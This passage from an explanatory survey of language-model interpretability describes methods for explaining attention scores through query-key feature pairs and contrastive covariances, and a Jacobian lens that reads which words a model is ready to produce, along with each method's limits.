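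In the multiple-choice question, attention went to the option with active "correct answer" features. The attention heads favoured these features in general, and more strongly when the context required a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the features on option B and strengthening them on the other options, and they consider the mechanism confirmed.

The method explains attention scores better than attention patterns, because the weight on each position depends on the scores of all the positions. In "The river bank", a score of 2 gave "river" a weight of 0.79. If "The" had scored 4 instead of 0, the weight of "river" would have been 0.12, even though its own score and the feature pairs that produced it stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from a word.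 The lists are also long. With 200 active features at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs for a single attention head.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a simpler example of both halves of an explanation. In a text about opposites, a few attention heads carry information from position 5 to position 8. The query-key features explain the "where", since the features at position 5 that attract attention relate to "large" and "opposite". The output-value circuit then supplies the "what" by turning the representation of "large" into that of "small".

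Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a person has chosen, as TCAV does. For each query, they take one key that matches it in that property and one that doesn't, while keeping the other known property the same. They then calculate

ΔC = average of q·kᵀ for matching keys − average of q·kᵀ for non-matching keys

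The remainder is the part of the interaction that depends on the chosen property. Factorising the matrix ΔC gives the directions that represent this property in the queries and in the keys.

The first test of the method used small attention heads trained on artificial data with two known properties. The method found the right number of directions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping the values along these directions between two positions moved all the attention from one position to the other, while swapping along random directions had much less effect. When the head had too few dimensions, it mixed the properties, and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

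Lee and colleagues then applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one application, they studied attention heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Because the contributions of the properties add up, the method also shows how much of each attention score the properties leave unexplained. It can't identify what the unexplained part contains, and a person has to think of a property before testing it.

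Much of the evidence on attribution graphs comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. Researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode have since worked with them to replicate and extend this research, and published the results on Neuronpedia.

### Words the model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way to read content at each position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a trained dictionary of features. It measures how a small change in the vector at one position would affect the model's final vectors at that position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

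J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_l,t is the vector in layer l at position t. Multiplying a vector by J_l and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the highest-scoring word across several layers was "orange", although neither the sentence nor the output mentioned fruit. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

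The lens covers only a small part of the representation. The researchers approximate each vector by a few of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25, which never account for more than 10% of the variance in a layer. This share of variance does not measure the share of computation. For vectors that represent a single concept, the share of variance was typically 6–7%, but exchanging only that part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was exchanged. The small part therefore matters far more for what the model can report, which is what the lens was designed to find.

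A model can use a property that the lens doesn't show. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage that required an adjective, it correctly supplied one, but "adjective" appeared among the lens's top words only when they asked which part of speech came next. A word's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the property. The lists are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, so the lens reveals little about how the model builds its representations from the text.

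The basic version also has one direction per token, so it can't represent a concept that takes several tokens to name, and it uses the same direction for both meanings of "bank". A reader would have to infer the meaning from the other words on the list. In the citrus experiment, for example, "lemon" and "fruit" suggest that "orange" meant the fruit, not the colour.
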